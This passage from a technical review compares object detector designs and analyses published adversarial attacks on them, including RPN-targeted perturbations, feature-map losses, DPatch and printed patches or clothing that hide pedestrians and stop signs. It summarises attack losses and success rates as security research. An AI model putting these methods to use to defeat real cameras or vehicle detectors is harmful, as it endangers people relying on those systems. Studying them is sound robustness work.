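The fixed cost of this detector is therefore equal to the work on 75 regions. Filling in the other rows from this formula gives:

| Proposals | mAP, % | Time, in units of c | Share of the time for 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 35.4 | 375 | 100% |
| 100 | – | 175 | 47% |
| 50 | about 34 | 125 | 33% |
| 10 | 29 | 85 | 23% |

Going from 50 proposals to 10 saves little more time and lowers mAP by five points. The loss is greater in scenes with many objects, which the average doesn't show. A detector with 10 proposals can find a single parked car as well as before, but it can't find all 30 pedestrians at a crossing.

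Cutting the list to 50 proposals saves two thirds of the time with Inception ResNet but, by the estimate above, only 9 percent in the original Faster R-CNN. The saving is large with Inception ResNet because the second stage runs the backbone's remaining layers on every region, and in this backbone those layers take a lot of computation. R-FCN also uses region proposals, but it runs nearly all of its layers once for the whole image and cuts out the regions just before the final prediction, so using fewer proposals saves almost no time. With a ResNet backbone, Faster R-CNN with 100 proposals was about as fast and as accurate as R-FCN with 300. How much slower a two-stage detector is therefore depends on how many proposals it uses and how much computation it does on each, and an engineer can change both.

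### Detectors without anchor boxes

Later designs removed parts that SSD and Faster R-CNN share, starting with the anchor boxes. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace this development in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. They work at Ultralytics, the company that developed several YOLO versions.

FCOS, an anchor-free detector, predicts a class and a box directly at each position of the feature maps. It describes the box by the distances from that position to the box's four sides, so no one has to choose anchor sizes and shapes in advance. The car in the earlier street photograph was 330 pixels wide and 150 high, with its centre at (510, 300). From the position (496, 304), the correct distances are 151 pixels to the left side, 179 to the right, 79 to the top and 71 to the bottom.

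The YOLO detectors from Ultralytics have been anchor-free since YOLOv8. For a 640 by 640 image, they make predictions at 8,400 positions, on grids of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells. Like SSD, they classify every position in one pass, so they are still one-stage detectors, and they normally still need NMS.

A detector may learn nothing from a very small object during training. Training usually selects grid positions inside the object's hand-drawn box, and a box narrower than the finest grid's spacing (8 pixels) may contain none. For YOLO26, Jocher and colleagues treat any side shorter than 8 pixels as 16 pixels long when they select positions, but keep the true box as the target. In a test on an earlier model, this raised average precision on small objects from 29.0 to 29.6.

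### DETR and its successors

DETR, introduced in 2020, dropped both anchor boxes and NMS. It uses a fixed number of queries, which are lists of numbers learned in training. A transformer, a network in which each element can draw on information from all the others, combines the queries with the image features. Each query then produces either one box with a class or the label "no object", so the number of queries limits the number of detections.

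To learn this, DETR needs a rule for deciding which query should have found which object. It uses Hungarian matching, which pairs each hand-drawn box with a different query so that the total cost is as low as possible. The cost is low when the predicted class and box fit the object well. Suppose an image contains a car and a pedestrian, and three queries have these costs:

| | Car | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
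| Query 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Query 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Query 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Hungarian matching pairs query 2 with the car and query 1 with the pedestrian, because this gives the lowest total, 0.7. Pairing query 1 with the car looks best at first, but it leaves query 3 as the best remaining match for the pedestrian, for a total of 0.9. Query 3 has no partner in the chosen matching, so training pushes it towards "no object". If two queries both detect the car, only one is matched to it, so DETR gradually learns not to produce duplicates.

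Hungarian matching can't replace NMS when DETR runs, though some descriptions of DETR say it does, because the matching requires hand-drawn boxes and a new image has none. At inference, the software reads the output of each query and drops outputs with low confidence.

Early versions of DETR were accurate but slow. RT-DETR used a more efficient encoder, the part of the transformer that processes the image features, to make the design fast enough for real-time use. *RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) then trained a single network that can run in thousands of configurations. An engineer can trade accuracy for speed without retraining by changing the image resolution, the number of queries or the number of decoder layers, which refine the queries.

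RF-DETR is hard to place in either category. Its encoder gives class scores for positions across the image, and the software can use these scores to rank the queries and drop the weakest before the decoder refines the rest. This closely resembles a proposal list followed by a second stage. Robinson and colleagues note that removing the decoder effectively makes RF-DETR a single-stage detector, so the same trained model can work either way. Unlike an RPN, though, RF-DETR ranks its candidates by class score instead of objectness. Its queries can also influence each other in the decoder, whereas Faster R-CNN classifies each proposal separately.

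### YOLO without NMS

YOLOv10 and YOLO26 still make predictions at every position, but they also learn to give one box per object. YOLO26 has two sets of output layers, called heads, on the same backbone. The one-to-many head learns from up to ten positions per object, which gives it more examples, while the one-to-one head learns from a single position. During training, the one-to-many head's weight in the loss falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.1, and the one-to-one head's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.9. After training, YOLO26 by default runs only the one-to-one head, which returns at most 300 detections and needs no NMS.

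The one-to-one head works without NMS but is slightly less accurate, scoring 0.6 to 0.8 points lower on COCO than the one-to-many head with NMS across the five model sizes. Users can choose either head after training. Some software for running models on small devices doesn't support an operation that the one-to-one head needs, so the export tool automatically switches to the head with NMS for those formats. Whether an attacker could delay a camera that uses YOLO26 by flooding NMS therefore depends on which head it runs.

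*YOLO26*, an independent review by Chakrabarty (2026) based on Ultralytics' documentation, stresses that the running time no longer depends on the number of objects, and credits the removal of NMS with a 43 percent speed-up on ordinary processors. Jocher and colleagues reported a speed-up of up to 43 percent, but they compared the smallest YOLO26 with the smallest YOLO11, and these models also differ in how they predict boxes. In their step-by-step test on a graphics card, the listed time was 2.5 ms both before and after they added the one-to-one head. The design does make the running time steadier, but these figures don't show how much faster a detector becomes without NMS.

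The designs now differ in several independent ways:

| Detector | Anchor boxes | Selects candidates for further processing | NMS at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | yes | yes, usually 300 proposals | yes, twice |
| SSD, RetinaNet | yes | no | yes |
| FCOS | no | no | yes |
| Original DETR | no | no, the queries are the same for every image | no |
| RF-DETR | no | yes, by class score | no |
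| YOLO26, default | no | no | no |

The division between one-stage and two-stage detectors still describes the third column, but it no longer predicts whether a detector uses NMS, and it is a poor guide to speed. The individual steps in a detector matter more to an attacker than whether it is called one-stage or two-stage.

### Speed and accuracy now

Most recent speed figures come from the detectors' own developers, and small differences between the figures mean little. Robinson and colleagues found that the paper on D-FINE, a detector that builds on RT-DETR, listed a competing model as 25 percent faster than that model's own developers had. They attribute such discrepancies mainly to graphics cards slowing down as they heat up, and reduced the problem by pausing for 200 ms between images. They also point out that published YOLO timings often leave out NMS.

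Numerical precision matters even more. On a T4, a data-centre graphics card, the medium YOLO11 took 18.7 ms with 32-bit numbers and 5.2 ms with 16-bit numbers. Papers often report the 16-bit version's speed with the 32-bit version's accuracy. For D-FINE, a simple conversion to 16 bits reduced average precision (AP) from 55.1 to 0.5, until Robinson and colleagues changed a setting in the export code. YOLO11's published AP was 51.5, but they measured 49.7 with 32 bits and 48.3 with 16.

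The table below gives AP on COCO, averaged over the ten IoU thresholds, and the time per image on a T4. Robinson and colleagues measured the first six models with 16-bit numbers. The YOLO26 rows are Ultralytics' own figures, and their AP is for the head that doesn't use NMS.

| Detector | AP | Time, ms |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11, medium | 48.3 | 5.1 |
| RT-DETR, smallest backbone | 49.0 | 4.4 |
| D-FINE, medium | 55.0 | 5.4 |
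| RF-DETR, nano | 48.0 | 2.3 |
| RF-DETR, medium | 54.7 | 4.4 |
| RF-DETR, 2x-large | 60.1 | 17.2 |
| YOLO26, nano | 40.1 | 1.7 |
| YOLO26, medium | 52.5 | 4.7 |
| YOLO26, extra-large | 56.9 | 11.8 |

The medium RF-DETR scores about two points higher than the medium YOLO26 in a similar time, but the two groups used different timing procedures. Both models are far ahead of the detectors from 2016. Even the smallest YOLO26 has a higher AP than the best single model Huang and colleagues tested, which needed nearly a second per image on an older card. YOLO26 is much slower without a graphics card, taking between 39 and 526 ms on a 2 GHz Intel processor, depending on the model size.

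Some detectors may also perform better on COCO than on other data. Robinson and colleagues trained and tested the same designs on 100 smaller datasets from different fields. The medium YOLO11 had an AP of 57.0 and the medium RF-DETR 61.7, and larger YOLO11 models did no better. The gap was widest for small objects, where the APs were 7.3 and 35.8. None of these tests measured robustness to attack.

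### Where engineers and researchers still use two-stage detectors

The main comparisons in both papers leave out conventional two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. Robinson and colleagues say these designs were historically the most accurate but slower. Jocher and colleagues describe YOLO as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, but they develop YOLO and so have an interest in that claim.

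Bose, Bhumireddy and N (2026), in *A Study on Real-Time Object Detection Using Deep Learning*, still call Faster R-CNN a leading choice for accurate detection in autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance. But they name no deployed systems, and the figures above give little reason to choose it for a new real-time system. A two-stage detector makes more sense where speed matters less, such as in analysing stored images, or where an organisation already has a working model. Two-stage designs have also done well on aerial photographs, where objects lie at any angle and the detector must predict rotated boxes.

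Security researchers still commonly use Faster R-CNN, as in the 2026 study of Hadamard-coded outputs. Many published attack results therefore concern a design that a new camera or car is unlikely to use.

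## Where can a perturbation act?

A perturbation always enters a detector through the pixels, but the attacker chooses which pixels to change and which of the network's internal values or outputs to disturb. Perturbations aimed at the backbone's feature maps have worked against both one-stage and two-stage detectors, while those aimed at one detector's outputs often fail on others. In both designs, changing only background pixels can hide an object.

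### Targets inside the network

In Faster R-CNN, an attacker can try to distort the shared feature maps, the RPN's objectness scores or offsets, or the classes and boxes from the second stage. In a one-stage detector, the only targets are the feature maps and the dense head, which predicts a class and a box at every position. In YOLOv2, the dense head multiplies an objectness score by a class probability, so an attacker can remove a detection by lowering either one.

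Both stages use the same feature map, so an attack on the RPN also disturbs the second stage, even if the attacker's loss has no term for it.

*DetectorDetective*, by Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, presents a tool that displays the maps inside Faster R-CNN for a clean image and its attacked version. In a photograph of a kite, the attack caused false detections across the sky. The finest feature map already showed scattered activity there, as did the objectness scores computed from it. In a photograph of a train, the attack left the class correct but moved the box. The finest feature maps looked much the same as those for the clean image, and clear differences appeared only at coarser levels, including in the RPN's offsets. These are single examples, and the maps show where the signal changed but don't prove which change caused the error.

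### Attacking the proposals

Faster R-CNN can't report an object that none of its proposals covers. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, designed an attack around this weakness. Its loss uses only the RPN's outputs. It covers every proposal that overlaps a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and has an objectness score above 0.4:

L = Σ log(s) + Σ [(Δx − τ)² + (Δy − τ)² + (Δw − τ)² + (Δh − τ)²]

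Here s is the objectness score, the four Δ terms are the predicted offsets, and τ is a very large offset of 100,000. Minimising the first sum lowers the scores, and minimising the second pushes the boxes away from their objects. As written, the second sum dominates because its slope is about 200,000 for each offset, while the slope of log(s) is below 2.5 for any score above 0.4.

Li and colleagues altered 3,000 COCO images and measured mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They also tested R-FCN, which uses an RPN but whose weights the attack never used. The table gives mAP in percent for four of the six detectors:

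| RPN used to compute the perturbation | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | R-FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.2 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 60.1 |
| VGG-16 | 5.1 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.8 | 10.5 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.8 | 50.0 | 16.8 | 52.0 |
| Five perturbations added and scaled | 37.5 | 31.3 | 37.9 | 47.0 |

Random noise lowered accuracy by less than one point. The attack nearly disabled the detector whose region proposal network (RPN) it used, even though its loss did not include the second stage. But a Faster R-CNN that differed only in its backbone kept most of its accuracy. The attack therefore exploits one particular RPN and its backbone much more than a weakness common to all RPNs.

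The experiment also can't show how much of the damage came from bad proposals and how much from distorted features. To separate the two, a researcher could run the second stage on proposals from the clean image and features from the attacked one. If mAP stayed low, the distorted features would be enough to explain the failure.

*Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) also targets objectness scores and offsets, but weights each box's offset term by its score. The attack therefore concentrates on the boxes most likely to reach the second stage.

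### Is the RPN a common bottleneck?

SSD and YOLO predict boxes in much the same way as an RPN. On this basis, Li, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *TransRPN*, called the RPN a common bottleneck of object detectors and tried to attack many of them through it. Their loss no longer uses the RPN's scores or offsets, however. It measures how similar the feature maps of the clean and altered images are:

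L = (1/k) Σ (f · f′) / (|f| |f′|)

Here f is a feature map of the clean image, flattened into a list of numbers, f′ is the same map for the altered image, and k = 3 is the number of maps. Each term is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles. In the VGG-16 version, the maps come from the 7th, 10th and 13th convolutional layers. Ren and colleagues describe how the two stages of Faster R-CNN share all 13 of VGG-16's convolutional layers, so the attack named after the RPN targets the backbone.

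Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 COCO images, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 15 steps out of 255. They also tried losses based on the RPN's objectness scores and on its offsets. These are mAP figures in percent for perturbations computed on the VGG-16 version:

| What the loss targets | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG-16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
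|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47 | 58 | 41 | 42 | 40 |
| Objectness scores | 2 | 36 | 34 | 39 | 34 |
| Offsets | 2 | 22 | 29 | 36 | 27 |
| Feature maps | 0 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

All three losses disabled the detector they were computed on, but only the feature loss severely damaged all the other detectors too. The feature loss alone reduced SSD on VGG-16 to 6 percent, while adding the objectness loss weakened transfer and reduced it only to 14 percent. Li and colleagues suggest that losses on the final outputs fit one RPN too closely.

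An attack on the final class predictions has the same limitation. The TransRPN paper compares its method with DAG, an older attack of that kind, on PASCAL VOC 2007. DAG reduced Faster R-CNN's score from 70 to 5 percent but SSD300's only from 68 to 64 percent, although both detectors used VGG-16. TransRPN reduced Faster R-CNN's score to 4 percent and SSD300's to 26 percent.

An attack can transfer between detectors without using an RPN. In another comparison, Li and colleagues tested a method that computes its perturbation on an image classifier. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, it reduced SSD with VGG-16 from 23 to 8 percent and Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 from 22 to 12 percent. TransRPN reduced them further, to 4 and 0 percent, but the two methods also use different losses. The common weakness is more likely to lie in the features that networks learn for recognising images than in the proposal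 step.

However, using the same type of backbone as the target does not guarantee a strong attack. A perturbation from the ResNet-50 version of TransRPN left SSD with ResNet-50 at 31 percent, while one from the VGG-16 version reduced the same detector to 16 percent. Li and colleagues suspect that ResNet's more complex structure makes its gradients less general.

An attacker may also know the exact backbone, because developers often start from one that anyone can download. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes an attack for this case. Like TransRPN, the attack reduces the cosine similarity between clean and altered features, but it needs only the public backbone.

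### Why pixels outside an object matter

With VGG-16, the RPN's receptive field is 228 by 228 pixels; with a smaller backbone, it is 171 by 171. When the larger field is centred on the car in the earlier street photograph, the car fills about 66 percent of it. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high fills only 2 percent. The other 98 percent contains road, buildings and anything an attacker has added around the pedestrian.

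These surroundings can still affect the second stage. It crops the feature map to the proposal, but each cell there already depends on pixels farther out. The RPN's window has a receptive field of 228 pixels and is three cells wide, with cells 16 pixels apart, so a single cell has a receptive field of 228 − 32 = 196 pixels. The features cropped for the car can therefore depend on pixels up to about 98 pixels beyond its edges, though the farthest ones have little influence.

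*Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) points out that R-CNN ran the network on each region separately, so a change elsewhere in the image could not affect that region's class scores. Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLO process the whole image once to save time, and as a result they learn to use context. Context usually helps, since a blurred shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a boat.

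Saha and colleagues tested the risk on YOLOv2 by placing a 100 by 100 pixel patch, less than 6 percent of the image, in the top-left corner of 416 by 416 images. For each of the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, they used only images in which no object of that class touched the patch. They also ignored false detections at the patch, so that mAP could fall only if the attack affected the rest of the image. A white patch and a random-noise patch had no effect. A patch computed separately for each image reduced mAP from 76.0 to 55.4 percent. The largest losses, about 35 points, were for trains and aeroplanes.

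This attack lowered the class probabilities. Another version targeted objectness and reduced mAP to 58.5, so both parts of the dense head were vulnerable. A single patch per class, reused on new images, did about as much damage as the individual patches. On KITTI, a set of driving images, such patches reduced average precision from 59.0 to 31.8 percent for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 percent for people.

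To check that context was responsible, Saha and colleagues reduced YOLOv2's receptive field by shrinking the filters in its later layers to a single cell. The patch then had no effect, but mAP on clean images fell from 76.9 to 59.6 percent. Another method added a training penalty when features outside a box influenced its class score. It kept clean mAP at 76.1 and raised mAP under attack from 56.2 to 64.8. Context was therefore a cause of the weakness, and the detector could rely on it less with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The experiments covered only YOLOv2, so they don't show how strongly Faster R-CNN depends on context.

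In transformer-based detectors, an image feature can directly influence a distant prediction. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked DETR with a patch that draws the attention of all its queries to one location. DETR then failed to detect the remaining objects.

### DPatch

*DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the best-known early patch against detectors, reported more dramatic but less reliable results. It placed a 40-by-40-pixel patch in the corner of each image and trained the patch as if it were the only object there. On PASCAL VOC 2007, mAP fell from 75.1 to 2.9 percent for Faster R-CNN and from 65.7 to a reported 0 for YOLO, although the class scores listed for YOLO average 3.4. In both detectors, the candidate regions gathered around the patch.

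A patch trained on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN's accuracy to 1.7 percent, and one trained on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's to almost 0. Liu and colleagues also compared a fixed patch with one placed at random. Faster R-CNN's accuracy was about 25 percent in both cases, so they concluded that location doesn't matter.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found a serious flaw. The DPatch training never limited pixel values to the valid range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel could take a value that no image file or printer can reproduce, and it could send a far stronger signal through the network than any real colour. They repeated the attack on YOLOv3 and compared it with their own patch, which increases the detector's loss on the objects already in the image. The table gives mAP on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

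| Patch | Any pixel value | Valid pixel values only |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 55.4 | 55.4 |
| DPatch | 9.2 | 39.6 |
| Lee and Kolter | 0.25 | 13.8 |

The valid patches also varied in position, size, angle and brightness, so the pixel limit may not explain the whole difference between the columns. But under the same conditions, DPatch was much weaker than the new patch. Lee and Kolter suspect that DPatch's loss rewards the detector for finding the patch and barely penalises it for finding everything else.

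Lee and Kolter then printed their own patch and held it up to a webcam. It suppressed objects it didn't cover, but it had less effect on objects farther away, so location does matter, at least for this patch. It also failed against some high-confidence detections. They did not test Faster R-CNN, so the original DPatch figures for that detector, including those on transfer, remain weak evidence about valid images.

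An attack from outside the object has to work while the object itself is intact. *Out-of-Bounding-Box Triggers* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore also targets the feature maps just before the prediction layers, making them resemble those of the same image with the object covered by a grey rectangle. Its patch, placed outside the bounding box of a stop sign, hid the sign in 66.6 percent of test images for YOLOv3 and 58.6 percent for YOLOv5. Without the feature-map term, the best rates were 64.8 and 52.6 percent. An adapted version of Lee and Kolter's attack, using the same loss on the detector's outputs, reached 35.8 and 32.0 percent.

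### Small changes in the background

DPatch and the patches that followed it are easy to see. Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, tested whether faint changes in a few background areas could also disrupt detection. They attacked five versions of Faster R-CNN through the RPN and eight one-stage detectors through their final outputs. The one-stage detectors included SSD, YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two designs derived from SSD.

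The loss has three terms. The first raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class for boxes that correctly cover an object. For an RPN, the only wrong class is "background". The second pushes these boxes' offsets away from their true values. The third creates phantom boxes by raising the highest object score of boxes that lie entirely in the background and overlap a patch.

The method groups nearby objects and starts with three patches per group, placed where the gradient is strong and at least a minimum distance from the objects. It then enlarges the patches step by step. On 2,000 COCO images, random noise in the patches had little effect. With all three loss terms, mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell by about 42 percent of its original value for both two-stage and one-stage detectors. At a threshold of 0.7, it fell by 40 percent for the two-stage detectors and 47 percent for the one-stage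 detectors.

The similar averages do not show that both designs are equally robust, because the one-stage detectors faced a looser limit. Li and colleagues limited distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR falls as the mean squared change in pixel value (MSE) rises, so a lower PSNR means more distortion. The minimum PSNR was 35 decibels for two-stage detectors and 30 decibels for one-stage detectors. These limits allow typical changes of about 4.5 steps out of 255 for two-stage detectors and 8.1 for one-stage detectors, so the squared error can be 3.2 times as large for one-stage detectors.

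The separate terms reveal a difference that the combined result hides. The table gives the average percentage of mAP lost in each group, calculated from the results for the individual detectors:

| Loss term | Two-stage, IoU 0.5 | One-stage, IoU 0.5 | Two-stage, IoU 0.7 | One-stage, IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class for real objects | 32 | 24 | 34 | 28 |
| Shifted boxes | 29 | 30 | 38 | 40 |
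| Phantom boxes | 20 | 38 | 18 | 32 |

The phantom-box term degraded the one-stage detectors nearly twice as much as the two-stage ones. A plausible reason is that the second stage must still assign a class to a phantom proposal. The looser distortion limit may also have contributed.

### Does the second stage repair shifted boxes?

Li and colleagues claim that shifting boxes works less well on two-stage detectors because the second stage adjusts each box again. The averages in the table give this claim little support. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, the losses were 38 and 40 percent. This threshold is a better test than 0.5, which a slightly shifted box can still pass.

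The answer depends heavily on the backbone. This table shows mAP at a threshold of 0.7 when the attack used only the offset term:

| Detector | Backbone | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | VGG-16 | 48.7 | 38.0 | 22% |
| SSD | VGG-16 | 37.0 | 18.0 | 51% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 52.7 | 35.1 | 33% |
| SSD | ResNet-50 | 37.2 | 25.4 | 32% |

With VGG-16, the result fits the claim. With ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN lost as large a share of its score as SSD did, even though the attacker was allowed less distortion. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-152 did even worse, falling from 60.0 to 27.2.

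A second adjustment can correct only some errors in a proposal. In the earlier example of the car, an error of 0.2 in the horizontal offset shifts the proposal by 72 pixels and leaves an IoU of about 0.64 with the car, so the second stage may still correct it. With an error of 0.5, the IoU drops to 0.29. Training treats a proposal with so little overlap as background, so the second stage is more likely to reject the box than to correct it. The second stage also works from features that the same perturbation has distorted.

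### Distance, size and depth

Li and colleagues found that, on the five two-stage detectors, patches did less damage to existing detections when they were farther from the objects, which fits the bell-shaped influence within a receptive field. The attack needed an average of 3 patches per object in the most spread-out scenes and 1.2 in the most crowded, because one patch could disturb several neighbouring objects.

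Small objects were far more vulnerable than large ones. The next table compares the smallest and largest of four size groups at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Faster R-CNN with | Smallest objects | Loss | Largest objects | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 19.5 → 4.4 | 77% | 64.1 → 60.7 | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | 20.1 → 2.7 | 87% | 70.4 → 64.3 | 9% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.0 → 4.6 | 77% | 72.0 → 43.2 | 40% |

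Changes in the background had almost no effect on the detection of large objects with VGG-16, but they did affect it with the much deeper ResNet-152. Deeper networks generally have larger receptive fields, so we would expect this difference if background patches act through context, but the two backbones also differ in other ways.

The size of a feature's receptive field depends largely on the detector's backbone, which complicates a common explanation of why two-stage detectors might resist local changes better. Nguyen and colleagues say that features in Faster R-CNN have a smaller receptive field than those in one-stage detectors such as YOLOv4. That may be true of the models compared, but an engineer who replaces VGG-16 with a deeper network can lose some of this protection without changing the two-stage design.

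### Does a perturbation carry over to the other design?

The faint background patches barely transferred between the two designs. With both detectors using VGG-16, patches computed on Faster R-CNN reduced SSD's score only from 48.3 to 46.7 percent, and patches computed on SSD reduced Faster R-CNN's from 62.4 to 60.3. Patches transferred somewhat better between related detectors, with those computed on YOLOv3 reducing YOLOv2's score from 46.6 to 39.9.

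More recent patch results show a similar gap, but it depends on the direction of transfer. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches against pedestrian detectors. A patch trained on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 87 percent of the time, while patches trained on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN only 4 to 30 percent of the time. Patches trained on Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, succeeded against YOLO models about 74 percent of the time, but YOLO-trained patches succeeded against Deformable DETR only 16 to 62 percent of the time. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) found that its attack transferred among DETR models but had limited success on other networks. The paper attributes the limited success to the attack's loss, which uses intermediate outputs specific to DETR.

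However, attacks can transfer between detectors with different designs. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports that images altered to fool YOLOv8 also fooled Faster R-CNN in 80 percent of cases and RetinaNet in 84 percent. DAG achieved 16 percent in the same comparison. TransRPN also transferred from a two-stage detector to one-stage detectors, by changing the whole image and targeting the backbone's features. The background patches may therefore have failed to transfer as much because of their small area and output-specific loss as because of the difference between the designs.

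## How can detections be removed, invented, relabelled or moved?

An attacker who wants to remove an object from a detector's output has to suppress every box that could represent it. In principle, removing an object from a two-stage detector's output should be easier than inventing one, because either stage can reject a real object but a phantom box has to pass both. Test results partly support this, but they conflict on whether one-stage or two-stage detectors lose real objects more easily.

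### Removing an object

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of preset boxes usually overlap an object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes the rest. If an attack suppresses only that box, NMS keeps the next best one, and the object is still detected, with a slightly different box.

Suppose 30 boxes around a pedestrian normally score above the confidence threshold, and an attack leaves each of them a 5 percent chance of staying there. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one box survives is

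1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

The detector still finds the pedestrian in 79 percent of cases, although the attack suppresses 95 percent of the boxes. To lower the detection rate to 5 percent, the attacker would have to cut each box's chance of surviving the attack to 0.17 percent.

In practice the boxes' chances of surviving are correlated. Neighbouring boxes depend on many of the same pixels, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so a perturbation that disrupts the features of a person lowers many scores together. As an invented example, suppose it suppresses all 30 boxes in 90 percent of images and leaves each box a 50 percent chance of surviving in the other 10 percent. Each box still survives 5 percent of the time on average, but the pedestrian now stays in the output in only 10 percent of images. Wu and colleagues observed scores falling together in YOLOv2, where a patch lowered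 the objectness scores across the area of a person.

Attackers can also target all the boxes at once. Wu and colleagues trained patches to lie over people's bodies, using the loss

L = Σ max(s + 1, 0)²

Here s is a box's raw score, which is positive if the detector finds an object there. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a box with a score of 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing. The optimisation therefore concentrates on the boxes most likely to survive. For Faster R-CNN, the scores came from the RPN alone. The table gives average precision for people on COCO, in percent:

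| Detector | No patch | Plain grey patch | Patch trained on this detector | Share lost to the trained patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, one feature map | 78.7 | 45.9 | 24.5 | 69% |
| Faster R-CNN, several feature maps | 82.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 | 71% |
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 | 83% |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 17.8 | 78% |

Much of the loss in detections comes from covering the body, as the grey patch shows. The trained patches removed somewhat more detections from the one-stage detectors than from Faster R-CNN, but the Faster R-CNN patches were trained on images much smaller than the test images, which confounds the comparison.

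*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) suggested another reason why detectors might resist attacks. A pattern on an object appears at a different place in each overlapping box, so it has to work at many positions and scales. Later attacks managed this by optimising over many boxes together. Even so, *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* reports that attacks on images with overlapping boxes needed more steps and more distortion for similar success.

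### Has the box gone, or only moved?

A success rate for removal depends partly on the IoU that a box needs to count as a detection of the person. If an attack only moves boxes, its success rate climbs steeply as this threshold rises. *AdvSerial*, which tested patterned clothing against pedestrian detectors, found little such change. Against YOLOv2, its success rate was 89.7 percent at IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 and 91.8 percent at 0.7, so the pattern mostly suppressed boxes rather than moved them. At 0.9 the measure is useless, because even a plain white patch counted as a success 98.9 percent of the time.

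The same pattern, trained on YOLOv2, reached 77 to 80 percent against Faster R-CNN over that range. In the paper's own transfer comparison, however, no pattern trained on a YOLO model exceeded 30 percent against Faster R-CNN. Because these results conflict, neither is reliable evidence about the two-stage design.

The other threshold is the confidence below which the software drops a box. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) varied it in tests on images of single people. Attacks on the smaller version of Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, succeeded 4.5 percent of the time at a threshold of 0.1 and 81.2 percent at 0.4. In most cases, then, the attack lowered the confidence without erasing the detection, so an operator using a lower threshold would still have seen the person, along with more false detections.

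### Removal in detectors without NMS

Because YOLOv10 and YOLO26 learn to give one box per object, it might seem that an attacker has to suppress only that box. However, the detector still computes scores at the neighbouring positions, and a perturbation that lowers one score may raise another. The October 2026 figures from *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* do not suggest that removal is easier without NMS. These are attack success rates in percent:

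| Detector | NMS by default | Threshold 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11, small | yes | 67.2 | 73.1 | 78.3 | 83.8 |
| YOLO26, small | no | 40.7 | 56.7 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| RT-DETRv2 | no | 34.7 | 49.8 | 61.9 | 68.6 |

Both detectors without NMS did better than YOLO11 at every threshold, but the three models also differ in architecture and training, so the absence of NMS may not explain the advantage. *AdvSerial* found no clear pattern either. With its YOLOv2-trained clothing, recall was 64 percent for YOLOv8, 67 percent for YOLOv10 and 92 percent for YOLOv12, using the smallest version of each. Of these three, only YOLOv10 is designed to run without NMS. Precision stayed above 91 percent for all three, so the clothing hid people without producing many false detections.

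NMS-free detectors are also vulnerable. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternately trained patches to evade YOLOv10 and retrained YOLOv10 to withstand them. Patches from later rounds also worked better against other detectors, and retraining alone did not make YOLOv10 robust. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* concluded that the attention mechanism in transformer-based detectors gives no additional protection.

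### Two filters

In Faster R-CNN, an attacker can remove the detection of a real object by making either the region proposal network (RPN) or the second stage reject it, but an invented detection has to pass both.

Suppose an attack can make each stage err in the desired way 60 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, removal succeeds in 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84 percent of cases and invention in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent. If the two stages always err together, both rates are 60 percent. The true rates probably lie between these two cases, because both stages use the same feature map. Whatever the relationship between the errors, removal is at least as likely as an error in the weaker stage, and invention is at most as likely as an error in the stronger one.

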